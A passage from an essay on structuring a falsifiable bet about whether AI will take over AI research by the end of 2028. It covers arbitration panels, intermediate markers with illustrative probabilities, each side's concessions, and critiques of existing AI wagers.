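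Each side should name its panellist now, and those two panellists should then choose the third without waiting for a dispute. The parties to the growth bet will choose an arbiter only when a dispute arises, and by then each side will want someone sympathetic. To limit what companies have to reveal, the inspector can publish just a yes or no answer to each question.

If no company admits an inspector, outsiders can run the ability test on publicly available AI, using projects from university laboratories. A pass would be good evidence that AI has the ability, but a failure would be inconclusive because companies may have better unreleased systems. After a failure, the panel should rule "unknown" rather than "no", calculate the scores under each possible answer, and revisit the ruling at the end of 2030 in case the records have come out.

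### Markers on the way to 2028

The two sides also need earlier results on which their predictions differ. Success at coding alone wouldn't be enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so a sceptic about research could accept it. The markers below concern research itself, and the probabilities are invented.

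| Marker | Enthusiast | Sceptic | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2027, AI passes the ability test on one-week projects | 80% | 40% | Favours enthusiast 2 to 1 | Favours sceptic 3 to 1 |
| By December 2027, AI controls 40% of research computing at one company | 60% | 10% | Favours enthusiast 6 to 1 | Favours sceptic 2.25 to 1 |
| By June 2028, AI passes the ability test on three-month projects | 65% | 13% | Favours enthusiast 5 to 1 | Favours sceptic 2.5 to 1 |

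After each marker, both sides should update their probabilities for the later ones, and the panel should use the updated figures. Otherwise a single burst of progress could count three times.

### What each side concedes

Before the test, both sides publish a probability for each possible result and write down what they will concede. The last column is based on a hypothetical outsider who starts out trusting both sides equally and considers only the final result.

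| Result at the end of 2028 | Enthusiast's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Concession | Outsider's trust in the enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has both ability and control | 50% | 4% | Sceptic: AI took over on time | 93% |
| Ability only | 20% | 16% | Enthusiast: there was no takeover. Sceptic: ability is no longer the obstacle | 56% |
| Control only | 5% | 5% | Both: companies accepted worse research, perhaps because it was cheaper or faster | 50% |
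| Neither | 25% | 75% | Enthusiast: his view of the pace was wrong, not just his luck | 25% |

The enthusiast can still make a new prophecy for 2031, but he has to say how his reasoning has changed. If the result is "neither", the sceptic can't claim that AI will never take over, because the test only covered the period up to 2028.

### What the sceptic has to risk

The sceptic's forecast that "AI will not take over AI research" has no date, so nothing could ever prove it right. It also has no criteria, so she could deny that any takeover was real. If she added "by the end of 2028" and accepted the same test, her forecast could be proved wrong. She should also predict something more specific than no takeover, such as that assessors will prefer the AI's work in fewer than 20 of the 100 projects. If they preferred it in 35, her forecast would be wrong too, even though the AI had failed the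 test.

Some sceptics have taken real risks. Under the bet described in Remmelt and Marcus, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three conditions are met by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus.) Two of the conditions are annual revenue below $1.6 billion for OpenAI and below $400 million for Anthropic. Both companies' revenues have already reached many times those amounts, so Remmelt has effectively lost.

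A sceptic can also choose thresholds that are too safe. deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* proposed a three-year bet that AI would not transform the economy. One condition, quoted in zeshen's *Shortform*, is that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, stays below 0.60. The American figure is a little under 0.5, so inequality could rise enormously and deBoer could still win. If he won, that would rule out an economic upheaval, but AI might still have had a large effect.

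A forecast's exceptions should be defined before the outcome is known. The July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the view that AI is a normal technology "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. It also argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who holds this view could accept that AI had taken over AI research and still keep the claim about jobs. But they should say beforehand whether such a takeover would count as the exception, because otherwise they can decide after seeing the result.

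### The objection that the test narrows the prophecy

The enthusiast may reasonably object that he meant something larger, such as a new way of doing science, which no sample of 100 projects could capture. Planned projects leave out the unplanned ideas that start new fields, so an AI could pass the test while still depending on a few people for such ideas. Kurzweil's bet is also an imperfect test, since an AI could fail the Turing test merely because its makers trained it not to pose as a person.

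The enthusiast can keep the larger prophecy and propose a better test of it, as long as he does so before the results come in. He can also say in advance how much of his confidence in the larger claim depends on this test. If very little does, passing should earn him very little credit for that claim. If no result in 2028 would lower his confidence, he can't logically count a success that year as evidence that he was right. The same applies to a sceptic whose confidence would survive any result.
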